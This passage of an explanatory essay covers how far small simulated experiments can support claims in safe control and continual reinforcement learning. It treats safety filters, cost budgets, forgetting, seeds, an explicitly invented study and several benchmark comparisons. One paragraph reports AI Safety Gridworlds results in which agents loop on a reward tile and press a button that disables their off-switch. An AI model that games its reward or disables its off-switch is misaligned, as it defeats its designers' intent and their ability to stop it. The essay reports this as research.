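# What small simulated experiments can establish in safe control and continual learning

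## Safe control and continual learning in small simulations

Safe control is a branch of control engineering and machine learning that studies how to keep a system, such as a robot arm, drone or car, within stated limits while it acts or learns to act. Continual learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn several tasks in sequence and still perform the earlier ones. Researchers in both fields usually test a new method in simulation first, often on a few tasks small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

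In a typical paper of this kind, researchers train the method on those tasks, count how often the simulated robot breaks a limit, record how close it comes to obstacles, and compare the results with those of a few older methods. Such a study takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and the cause of a failure is often easy to find. But it covers very few of the conditions the method would meet outside the simulator. How much it can prove depends on how the researchers design it and word their claim.

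### Keeping a system inside safe states

Control theory describes a system by its state, a list of numbers such as position and velocity. At each time step, a controller (called a "policy" in machine learning) reads the state and chooses an action. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. A safety constraint rules out some states or actions, such as a robot overlapping a wall or a motor exceeding a certain torque.

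A system can satisfy its safety constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. A heavy robot moving fast one centimetre from a wall has not hit it yet, but it cannot brake hard enough to stop in time. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) therefore tie safety to forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it at all later times. The system is safe if it starts in such a set and every state in the set satisfies the constraints. Forward invariance must hold for every starting point in the set and for all future time, so no finite number of test runs can establish it, and a proof needs a model of the dynamics.

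A safety filter changes a controller's proposed action when that action would lead to an unsafe state. For example, if a learned controller proposes full speed ahead and the filter computes that the robot could then no longer stop before an obstacle, the filter sends the motors a slower command. The filter does not depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal, so engineers can attach one to a neural network that nobody fully understands. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either let the action through or override it.

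One common construction uses a control barrier function, a function *b* of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Among all actions that satisfy

b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state)),

the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. Here α is an increasing function that starts at zero and never exceeds its argument. Suppose *b* is the distance to an obstacle and α(b) = 0.2b. A robot 50 cm away may then lose at most 10 cm of that distance in the next step, a robot 10 cm away at most 2 cm, and a robot at zero distance nothing at all, so the distance never turns negative. This simple choice of *b* suits a robot that can change its velocity at will. If the robot has inertia, *b* must take its speed into account too, or the robot may end up in a state where no available action satisfies the inequality.

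Other filters plan ahead. The one in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches at every step for a backup trajectory into a set of states already known to be safe, and changes the proposed input as little as necessary to keep such a trajectory available. Both kinds of filter use a model to predict the next state, so a filter designed for an empty cart may brake too late for a loaded one. Designers can leave a margin for model error, as Schoellig and colleagues describe, but the guarantee holds only for errors within that margin.

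Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, usually treats safety differently. Researchers pose a constrained decision problem (in full, a constrained Markov decision process): find the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. The cost *c* is a number that accumulates when a safety constraint is broken, and the cost budget *d* is the total allowed per episode, that is, per run of the task from start to finish:

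E[c(step 0) + c(step 1) + c(step 2) + …] ≤ d.

If a simulator counts every step in which the robot touches an obstacle and sets a limit of 25, a controller passes as long as it averages no more than 25 such steps per episode. This limit is realistic, since *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated safety tasks, uses a threshold of 25.

Because the limit applies to an average, nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 200 would satisfy it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of limit with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. One of its examples is a torque limit, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. So a controller described as "safe" may never break the constraint, or may only stay within a budget, and readers have to find out which is meant.

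Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as achieving high reward while satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. A controller that learns about obstacles only from the penalty for hitting them has to hit some during training. Those collisions matter much more on a real machine than in a simulator.

### Learning a sequence of tasks

A neural network that learns a second task with the weights it used for the first often gets worse at the first. Researchers call this loss of performance on earlier tasks forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which tasks arrive in sequence and researchers test the system on all earlier tasks after each new one. They want the system to retain old skills (stability) and learn new ones (plasticity)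 with limited memory and computation. Without those limits the problem would be trivial, since one could store a separate controller for every task.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remedies into three families. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, replay mixes stored data from old tasks into the new training, and expansion adds parts to the network.

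The same paper combines the two fields, using a Mars rover as its motivating example. The rover's parts wear out and the terrain changes, so its controller must adapt. The rover may return to ground it has already crossed, so it should not have to relearn that ground, and it must never tip over. Coursey and colleagues express these requirements as one optimisation problem. The controller must maximise reward on the current task while keeping reward on every earlier task within a small tolerance of its former level and keeping cost within a set limit on every task so far.

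Coursey and colleagues tested existing methods on the half-cheetah, a standard simulated runner. They assigned a cost of 1 whenever it exceeded about 3.2 m/s, and removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. They also used a damaged ant-like robot and a robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug. The methods they compared generally failed to satisfy the constraints and avoid forgetting at the same time, and their own regularisation-based variants only partly reduced the conflict. These results are evidence about abrupt changes known to the learner, with constraints that need to hold only on average, because they assumed these conditions.

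In principle, a continual learning method can also keep a fairly good average score on an old task while losing the safe way of doing it. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot arm that must stay on the surface of a sphere to avoid collisions. A common form of regularisation keeps the new weights near the old ones, on the assumption that nearby weights give nearly the same results. But nearby weights may well move the arm off the surface, and if the surface is the safety limit, even a small deviation is a violation.

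### What makes a benchmark a toy

A toy benchmark is a small simulated task, quick to run and simple enough to analyse, that researchers use to test a method. A task is more toy-like when it has few state dimensions, known dynamics, short runs, and hazards that the designer placed by hand. Researchers can find the largest possible safe set by computing it on a grid over all states, but the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Schoellig and colleagues point out. With 50 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional state needs 2,500 points and a six-dimensional one more than 15 billion. On a small enough task, researchers can therefore compute this set, at least approximately, and check a new filter against it, but such a grid is infeasible for the half-cheetah, which has 17 dimensions.

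Test suites range from small grid worlds to full physics engines. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built grids of at most ten by ten cells, with four actions and at most 100 steps per episode, each designed to expose one safety problem. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, offer a cart that balances a pole, with four state dimensions, and a quadrotor drone that moves only along a vertical line (two state dimensions) or in a vertical plane (six). The suite includes the equations of motion, and users can vary masses or add disturbances. In Safety Gym, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, a point-like robot, a car or a four-legged machine heads for a goal across a plane with unsafe areas. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended that suite with more robots, camera input and tasks for several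 robots at once. The hazards in the extended suite include pillars, fragile vases and moving objects. For continual learning, Pan and colleagues list suites based on 3D mazes, a cooperative card game and robot arms. The best known robot-arm suite, Continual World, presents manipulation tasks in an order set beforehand, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) classes as a predefined task sequence. *CRoSS* (2026), which presents a newer suite for robots, finds that evaluation is still often confined to synthetic or low-dimensional environments.

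Researchers have good reasons to use small simulations. Leike and colleagues argue that simplicity limits the confounding factors in an experiment. They treat their gridworlds as minimal checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) calls for environments simple enough that people adopt them but realistic enough to represent a meaningful robot. Yuan and colleagues measured simulation at 10 to 20 times real-time speed on a four-core computer, which makes many repeated runs practical.

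It is less clear what a method's success in a small simulation shows. In the standard set-up for continual learning, researchers split an image-classification dataset into parts and present them as successive tasks. Mitchell and colleagues grant that this set-up is reproducible, transparent and simple, but researchers test many methods in no other way, which encourages designs that fit the set-up and little else. Their argument concerns image classification but does not depend on images, and a field that keeps returning to the same few obstacle courses runs the same risk. Leike and colleagues' argument applies to failures and does not imply that success on a gridworld carries over to other environments.

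### Seeds, evaluation episodes and baselines

Three more terms belong to the way researchers run such a test.

A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, and the word also refers to the run itself. Training the same program with seeds 1 and 2 produces two different controllers because the initial weights and the random exploratory actions differ. The difference can be large. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that results in reinforcement learning may depend on the choice of seeds and of hyper-parameters, the settings that researchers fix before training.

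An evaluation episode is one test run of a trained controller, with learning turned off. The researchers put the robot at its starting point and record whether it reaches the goal and whether it hits anything on the way. A hundred evaluation episodes from one seed all test the same controller, so they provide little evidence about how a controller trained with another seed would perform.

A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new method against. Yuan and colleagues supply the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook controller derived from a linear model of the system, as a baseline for new learned controllers.

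### An invented example

The following study is invented. Nobody ran it, and its numbers only resemble those that small studies report.

A point robot with a top speed of 1 m/s crosses a plane with three fixed round obstacles. The simulator controls the robot and records its position ten times a second. The robot first learns task A, crossing with its normal mass, and then task B, the same crossing with double the mass. It trains on each task for 100,000 steps, in episodes of 200 steps.

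A hypothetical experiment compares Method F, a new safety filter that adjusts its rule as the robot moves and learns, with Method G, a baseline filter whose rule stays fixed. The researchers run each method with 5 seeds and 100 evaluation episodes per seed. They tuned F over 40 settings, with 2 seeds per setting, and left G at its defaults.

A violation here is a recorded overlap between the robot and an obstacle. An episode counts as at most one violation, however long the overlap lasts. Clearance is the distance between the surfaces of the robot and the nearest obstacle, and it is negative when they overlap. Success is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the far side.

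| | Method F (adaptive) | Method G (fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluation episodes | 500 | 500 |
| Evaluation episodes with a violation | 0 | 6 (five in one seed, one in another) |
| Smallest recorded clearance | 0.02 m | not reported |
| Training episodes with a violation | 40 of 5,000 | not reported |
| Tuning | 40 settings, 2 seeds each | none (defaults) |
| Success on A after learning A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
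| Success on A after learning B | 0.70 | 0.72 |

F had zero violations against six, and scored 0.95 against 0.80 on the first task. From these results, a researcher could easily write in an abstract that "F is safe and outperforms existing methods."

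## Deciding what a small study will claim

The data do not support either part of the claim that "F is safe and outperforms existing methods." "Safe" covers every run, including untested ones, but the robot hit obstacles in 40 training episodes under Method F. "Existing methods" implies more than one, but the researchers tested only one. The same data would support some narrower claims well. Researchers should choose the claim before they run anything, because different claims need different experiments. A single recorded run can show that something is possible, but a claim about a cause also requires testing a version of the method without the supposed cause.

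The table lists five kinds of claim in order of the evidence they need.

| Claim | Logical form | What one small study contributes | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | There is at least one case in which X happens | Proof | A bug or measurement error, so that X never happened |
| A general statement is false | Some case meets the statement's conditions and breaks its conclusion | Disproof | The case does not meet the conditions |
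| A mechanism causes an effect | With all else fixed, changing M changes Y | Good evidence under the conditions tested | Another difference between the two versions explains the effect |
| One method beats another on stated tasks | On these tasks, at this budget, F does better than G on average | An estimate with a margin of error | More seeds or a well-tuned G erase the difference |
| A method is broadly superior | Across a wide class of tasks, most of them untested, F beats its rivals | Weak support, or a refutation | Rivals win on a fair share of the class |

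### Showing that something can happen

One genuine case is enough to prove an existence claim, so the invented study proves that a robot under Method F can complete 500 evaluation episodes without a recorded overlap. It does not show how often another set of 500 episodes would have the same result.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish demonstrations of this kind from scientific studies and warn against confusing them. They trained one agent once in a small maze, and by the end it reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, close to the best possible. This run shows that the algorithm can learn the maze, but it may have been lucky. When they trained 30 agents with the same algorithm, performance differed widely between the best and the worst.

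*AI Safety Gridworlds* is an existence demonstration about safety. Leike and colleagues gave the learning agent a reward in each grid. Many of the grids also have a different performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In the boat race grid, the agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn as many points by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile without going around the track. In the off-switch grid, the way to the goal leads through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the freezing. An agent that maximises reward presses the button, although the designers want it to leave the off-switch alone.

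Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on each grid for a million steps. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN, an earlier game-playing algorithm. With some tuning, both A2C and Rainbow learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they scored poorly on the hidden measure where it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for guessing what the designers meant. The result still proves that an agent can do well by its reward and badly by its designers' standard.

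The study used 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training is unstable. The failures in the remaining runs still show that agents can fail, but dropping runs would distort any estimate of how often they do.

### Refuting a general statement

An existence demonstration matters most when it contradicts something people believed was true in general. A single case can refute a claim about all cases, and a small case does so as well as a large one. Tichy (1998) concedes to mathematicians that no amount of experimentation gives absolutely certain proof, but that limit applies to proving such claims, not to refuting them.

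The best-known refutation of this kind in reinforcement learning concerns value estimates. The value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for each state a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This works well if every state has its own entry in a table. On larger problems, learners use function approximation, which computes all estimates from shared weights, so a correction for one state also changes the estimates for others. They may also learn off-policy, estimating the value of one behaviour from data produced by another. When learners do both, the estimates can fail to converge even if the steps are small and the weights can represent the true values.

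Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, showed that this hope is false with a problem small enough to check by hand. The version now common in textbooks has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is zero, and setting all weights to zero gives exactly that. The behaviour under evaluation always moves to state 7, while the data cover all seven states equally often. The discount factor is 0.99, and eight weights determine the estimates:

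V(i) = 2wᵢ + w₈ for states 1 to 6, and V(7) = w₇ + 2w₈.

Suppose that w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight at 1. The estimates are then 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for state 7. Every state leads to state 7, so every estimate moves towards 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The shared weight w₈ rises, because six estimates are 8.88 too low and the estimate for state 7 is only 0.12 too high. But w₈ counts double in V(7), so when it rises, the target for those six states rises too.

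By symmetry, the first six states keep a common estimate *u*. Write *v* for the estimate of state 7. One update of every state with step size η then gives

u ← u + η(−10u + 9.88v)

v ← v + η(−12u + 11.83v).

Both growth rates of this linear system are positive (about 1.67 and 0.16), so the estimates grow without limit from any start except u = v = 0, however small η is. With η = 0.01, they rise from 3 and 12 to about 3.9 and 13.1 in the first round, and in the long run they double roughly every 42 rounds.

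The result depends on the source of the data. A system that followed the evaluated behaviour would reach state 7 after one step and stay there. Each update in state 7 changes *v* by −0.05ηv, which slowly shrinks *v* towards the true value of zero.

A counterexample must meet the conditions of the statement it is meant to refute. Baird's does, and since anyone can redo the arithmetic, a programming error cannot explain the result. But it does not refute narrower statements. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular algorithms may oscillate but must end up in a bounded region. One of these, SARSA(0), learns about the behaviour it is following. Earlier counterexamples also did not apply to a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so Fairbank and Alonso constructed new ones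 in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*.

The invented study also refutes some general claims. The collisions in 40 training episodes disprove the claim that Method F prevents collisions during learning. If its designers had claimed this only for a filter with an accurate model of the robot, and the model was wrong in those episodes, the collisions would not refute the claim. Success on task A fell from 0.95 to 0.70, which is strong evidence against the claim that a robot under Method F keeps what it learned first.

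### Isolating a mechanism

Method F adapts its rule and Method G does not, but the researchers also tuned F over 40 settings and left G at its defaults. Either difference could explain the result, so the comparison does not show that adaptation prevented collisions. To test that, they would have to compare F with a copy of F whose adaptation is switched off, and tune both in the same way.

Hooker (1995) drew this distinction for search algorithms in *Testing Heuristics*. In what he calls competitive testing, researchers race a new algorithm against older ones on standard problems and publish if it wins. The race shows which algorithm is faster but not why, because each contains every clever device its designer could think of. He uses "scientific testing" to mean a controlled experiment that changes one factor and checks a prediction.

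Hooker's main example is programs that decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every formula in a given set holds. Such a program picks a variable, tries both values and simplifies the formulas after each choice. The rule for picking the variable seems to affect speed a great deal. One explanation was that good rules make it as likely as possible that the remaining formulas have a solution. Hooker and a colleague built two models of this idea, but experiments clearly contradicted the models' predictions. A rival explanation was that good rules simplify the remaining formulas as much as possible, and the predictions from a model of this idea agreed with the experiments.

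The programs in this study were slower than some already published, so by competitive standards the study contributed nothing. Hooker had kept them simple to isolate the effect of the rule. He also recommends deliberately unrealistic test problems in which one characteristic varies while others stay fixed. A toy benchmark's artificiality is therefore an advantage when the claim is about mechanism. Hooker would use competitive testing to develop finished products and controlled experiments to do research.

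Following Hooker's advice, an experiment on Method F would have four conditions: normal or double mass, each with adaptation on or off. If adaptation helps because it corrects for the heavier robot, switching it off should cause many more collisions at double mass but hardly any more at normal mass. Hooker also advises measuring what the explanation predicts, which in his example was the size of the search rather than its running time. For Method F, the experiment would measure how early the filter brakes as well as the number of collisions.

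Experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works are less common than comparisons of methods. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, leaving out purely theoretical ones. They found comparisons in 131 papers and explanatory experiments in 51.

To show what the less common kind can reveal, Jordan and colleagues studied two ways of making a learner explore. One adds a bonus to the reward for trying an action it has seldom tried in that state:

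bonus = β / √(number of times the agent has taken this action in this state).

The other algorithm starts each episode in a state the agent has visited before, favoring rarely visited ones. Both ran in a grid of four rooms with two goals. One goal was ten steps from the start and worth 5 points, and the other was 17 steps away and worth 10. A third of the time, a different random action replaced the one the agent chose. Jordan and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times under each condition.

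They first varied β from 0 to 5. A larger β spread the agent's visits more evenly over states and actions, but the effect weakened as the bonuses shrank. At β = 5, the bonus starts as large as the reward at the nearer goal and falls to 0.5 only after a hundred tries, so the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonuses had decayed. When β was too low, the agent settled for the nearer goal and rarely explored further. A good value of β therefore depends on the rewards the agent will encounter, which its designer may not know in advance.

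Jordan and colleagues next measured how much time the agent spent in the farthest room. Agents with adaptive starts spent more time there than agents with bonuses, at both values of β they tried and at every level of randomness. This supports the explanation that changing the starting state helps the agent reach distant places. Finally, they compared the learned values with the best attainable values in every state, not only those along the usual route. Exploration, and adaptive starts in particular, improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best values, possibly because the step size never decreased, a hypothesis they left for another experiment.

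If they had compared only final scores, the winner might have depended on their choice of β, and they would not have known why it won. Their conclusions hold for a grid in which the learner can count its visits exactly. With a neural network, the learner must estimate those counts, and a poor estimate could make a sound idea perform badly. Jordan and colleagues therefore recommend studying the effect of the idea separately from the effect of the estimates.

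Controlled experiments can also overturn a popular explanation. Observers had credited agents that play Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, with a strategy called tunnelling, in which the player clears one column so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation with a version of the game whose state could be changed at any moment. A trained agent was given boards with only one brick left in a column, and the researchers timed how long it took to remove that brick. An agent that aims for tunnels should remove the last brick quickly in any column. The trained agent cleared a central column very fast but took about equally long over most of the others. It sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The test used a single trained agent, so it shows that an agent can look strategic without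 aiming for tunnels, but other agents may still aim for them.

### Beating a rival on stated tasks

A comparative claim is that F does better than G on average, on these tasks and with this training and tuning. A small study can estimate the difference, but the estimate may depend on a few runs. Five of G's six collisions came from one seed, so without that seed G would have one collision and F would have none.

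Hooker asks how much tuning of a competitor counts as equal to the tuning of one's own method, and sees no answer. The question disappears when he studies a mechanism, because the settings become one of the factors he varies. It remains when the aim is to find the better method, as in the comparison of F, with 40 settings, and G, with none. Reliable rankings can also take far more than five seeds. Jordan and colleagues put the number in the hundreds to thousands for each pair of algorithm and task, and advise researchers to present smaller comparisons as examples of what can happen.

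The researchers can still accurately claim that, in these two crossings, a tuned F had fewer evaluation episodes with a collision than an untuned G. This result does not show which filter is better to install.

### Claiming broad superiority

To claim that a method is broadly superior, researchers would need a defined class of tasks, a fair sample from it and strong competing methods. Hooker doubts that anyone could recognise a representative set of problems. He also describes a selection effect. Problems enter the standard set through papers whose new algorithm solved them, and later algorithms get published if they do well on that set. Over time, problems and algorithms come to fit each other, even if everyone is honest. A method with different strengths looks bad on the standard set, even if it would do well on many problems outside it.

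Jordan and colleagues compared eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments, including small tasks such as pole balancing and grids, and none was best on all of them. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each environment gets.

Researchers often generalize from a few easy tasks to a wide class by arguing that the other tasks are harder. Leike and colleagues argue this way from failure on a gridworld to failure in a real setting. Their argument assumes that the real setting contains whatever made the algorithm fail on the gridworld and offers no help in getting around it. The assumption is reasonable for a filter that brakes a robot too late on an empty plane, since a robot in a warehouse also has to brake.

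The converse means that an algorithm that succeeds on the easy case will also succeed on the hard one. This assumes that the hard case adds no new ways to fail, but hard cases are usually hard because they do. Method F kept the robot clear of three fixed obstacles. A moving obstacle can hit a robot that is standing still, and a filter that limits only the robot's approach will not prevent that. The converse is safe to assume only when the harder case differs in a way that provably does not matter, such as a rotation of the whole obstacle course.

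### Evidence on carrying results over

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, argued for small tasks and tested the argument on Rainbow. They estimated that the original 2018 evaluation, with five runs on each of 57 Atari games, took about 34,200 GPU hours, not counting tuning. They asked whether the original team would have reached the same conclusions on tasks that more laboratories can afford. They used four classic control tasks, the slowest of which trained in under two hours on an ordinary processor, and miniature versions of five Atari games. On each, they added Rainbow's six components to DQN one at a time and removed them from the full Rainbow in the same way.

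Combining all six components again gave the best agent overall, which was the original study's main conclusion. The effect of a component also varied from task to task, as before. The exception was distributional learning, in which the agent predicts the whole spread of possible future rewards instead of the average. It had helped on the full Atari games, but adding it alone to DQN sometimes hurt performance, for example on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. A researcher who had tried it only on Acrobot, and assumed that a method that fails on an easy task will also fail on a hard one, might have discarded a useful idea.

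Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran ten independent trials on the control tasks and got intervals too wide to support a conclusion. They increased the number to 100, which narrowed the intervals and took little extra computation. Running that many trials would be impractical on most large tasks, so a small task can give a much more reliable answer, though to a narrower question.

They also tested whether a new finding from the small tasks carried over to the larger games. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives less weight to large errors, but on all their small tasks it learned much better with the plain squared error. They then trained DQN on 60 full Atari games, with five runs each. The squared error with Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, did far better than the original pairing of the Huber loss with an older rule, RMSProp. With RMSProp, however, the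 Huber loss tended to do better. The finding carried over, but it depended on the rule for adjusting the weights, which they had kept fixed in the small experiments.

This is good evidence that experiments on small tasks can produce useful findings. It is weaker evidence that the original team would have discovered Rainbow that way, because Obando-Ceron and Castro knew which conclusion to look for. They acknowledge that revisiting a result is much easier than discovering it, and they do not ask for less work on large benchmarks.

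Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) used even simpler tasks in *MDP Playground*. A researcher can vary one difficulty at a time, such as noise or a delay before the reward, and a complete DQN run takes about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop. In a toy task where a body moves to a target, they found that there is a best length of time for the agent to hold each action. They then tuned this length on more complex simulated robots and in some cases doubled the default's performance. The general finding carried over, but the choice mattered much more on the half-cheetah than on simple tasks. A setting that is good enough on the toy task may therefore work badly on the harder robot.

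Rajan and colleagues expect only high-level insights from their toy tasks to carry over to complex environments, and think the tasks probably cannot separate agents that differ in finer details. They rule out using the tasks to choose settings for complex environments, which need larger networks and larger stores of past data. The moving body in their tasks has no interacting joints, so it cannot reproduce the difficulties of controlling a robot with many of them. They also exclude tasks whose rules change over time. Continual learning deals with such changes, so their results give no reason to expect that findings from a robot whose mass doubles between tasks would carry over to a larger robot.

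## Choosing and varying the control tasks

The choice of tasks can determine which control method does better in a comparison. The invented study tested Methods F and G on a single course with three fixed round obstacles. F may have had fewer collisions because it is the better filter, or because it suits that course. Researchers have to test both methods on different courses to find out which explanation is right.

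### Tasks that favour a method

A method can do well because the shapes and spacing of the obstacles suit it. A filter that pushes the robot straight away from the nearest obstacle works well among round, widely spaced obstacles. In a narrow gap, moving away from one obstacle brings the robot closer to another, and in a U-shaped recess the robot may get stuck. Researchers can check whether geometry explains a good result by moving two obstacles close together or replacing one with a wall that has a corner. If it does, collisions will be rare on the original course and common on the changed one, although both have the same number of obstacles.

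A task can also favor a method when the robot fits the method's assumptions. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a method called Safety Layer in *GUARD*, a suite of simulated tasks with many robots and hazards. The method replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts to be safe. On tasks with a series of goals and eight fixed hazards, it had the lowest cost of eight algorithms with a drone (0.20 per episode) and with a three-jointed arm (0.48). With a four-legged robot it had the highest cost, 45.98, almost six times that of an algorithm with no safety constraint. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which is less accurate for robots that move in more complicated ways. A researcher who had tried only the drone and the arm would have ranked Safety Layer safest.

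In a simulator, a filter can also use the exact equations that move the robot. Its predictions are then always right, so it can let the robot come within centimetres of an obstacle before braking. A typical sign of this is no collisions but very small clearances in many episodes. F's smallest clearance of 2 cm would fit this pattern, but a single small clearance could have other causes. To test for this, an experimenter can change the robot's mass or delay its position readings without updating the filter's model. A filter that depends on exact equations will start to fail after a small change.

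Other tasks are so easy that the results show zeros for every method, even a controller with no safety mechanism, so researchers should always run such a controller. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they ran unconstrained algorithms to show that doing its tasks well does not automatically result in safe behaviour. In Ji and colleagues' successor suite, Safety-Gymnasium, the unconstrained algorithm PPO exceeded the cost limit on all 26 single-robot tasks in the main comparison, with costs from 1.3 to 38 times the limit. The invented study has no unfiltered run, so nobody can tell how many of F's 500 evaluation episodes would have included a collision without the filter.

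A robot that never moves is usually safe if the hazards don't move either. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a four-legged robot has to walk to a series of goals, two of the eight constrained algorithms had zero cost and zero reward, and a third had zero cost and 5% of PPO's reward. These three would tie for first place if ranked by cost alone. Researchers can detect the problem by reporting success next to cost and by including a controller that does nothing. They can also send an obstacle towards the starting point, so that standing still is unsafe. F's success rate of 0.95 shows that it did not simply stop the robot on task A. After task B, however, the robot failed to cross in 30% of the episodes on A, and an episode in which it stops halfway counts as free of violations.

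### Three versions of one robot

Seemingly minor differences between two versions of a task can change the ranking of algorithms. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares three versions of the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. Two come from popular test suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. In Gym, the robot has three powered joints, and the episode ends when it falls. In the Control Suite, it has a fourth joint and a different reward, and the episode continues to step 1,000 even after a fall, but a fallen robot earns nothing. The third version is the Gym robot without the early ending.

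Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms on each version, with 30 seeds and the same settings. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the robot moves. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward, and moderate retuning did not help them. A researcher who had used only the Gym version might therefore generalise too far and recommend learning a model for both. Advising against it from the DeepMind results alone would also be generalising too far, because TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on that version.

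The early ending explains part of the reversal. Removing it from the Gym version hurt MBPO but made little difference to SAC and ALM. Voelcker and colleagues did not test the extra joint and the new reward separately, so the cause of ALM's failure is still unknown.

They also ran DIAYN, which receives no reward and learns a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. In its original tests on the Gym version, it learned varied movements. On the DeepMind version, it learned to move the robot straight into a fixed pose and hold it. Poses are easy to tell apart, and on this version the episode continues when the robot lies down, so the movements in the original tests seem to have depended on the environment's rules as much as on the algorithm.

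With 30 seeds, chance is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. The study shows that an algorithm that works on one version of Hopper may not work on another, but results from one robot cannot show how common such reversals are. Safety researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether an episode ends at the first collision. If a method's lead might depend on that rule, they should test the method with and without it.

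### More obstacles and a different winner

SPARK is a suite of simulated tasks for testing safety filters on humanoid robots. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a task in which a Unitree G1 robot has to reach targets among fixed obstacles. It first tests six filters with three seeds each, for 5,000 steps per run, and counts the steps in which any part of the robot overlapped an obstacle. SMA, a filter that reacts when the robot nears the edge of the safe set, had the fewest of these collision steps. PFM, which moves the robot as if obstacles repelled it, had the most but ended up closest to the target.

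They then ran five filters with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles. In the table, CBF is a control barrier function filter, and SSA and SSS are two other filters that define a set of safe states. The numbers are collision steps.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

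With 5 obstacles, four filters had no collisions, so this condition was too easy to separate them. CBF was the safest with 15 obstacles, and SMA was the safest with 30. PFM went from no collisions to more than twice as many collision steps as any other filter.

The evidence for the change in first place is weak. Ghosh and colleagues do not state how many seeds these counts come from. Each step of contact with an obstacle adds one to the count, so a single long contact could explain the difference between 96 and 106. Three filters also had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that the obstacles' positions mattered as well as their number. PFM's increase is more convincing because it is larger, but it too may come from only a few runs.

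Ghosh and colleagues also tested the filters with inaccurate information about the obstacles, in episodes of 2,000 steps. When they added random errors to the measured distances, PFM's collisions rose sharply at low and medium levels of error, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. When they gave the filters distances up to ten steps old, PFM had the fewest collisions. Testing only delay would therefore have favored PFM, even though it did worst in a crowd. Full runs often took several hours per seed, which limited their number. Ghosh and colleagues warn against applying the results to all SPARK tasks.

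### The record of one algorithm since 2017

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm with a much longer record. It changes a controller in small steps and accepts only changes that satisfy

J(current) + E[A(state, action)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

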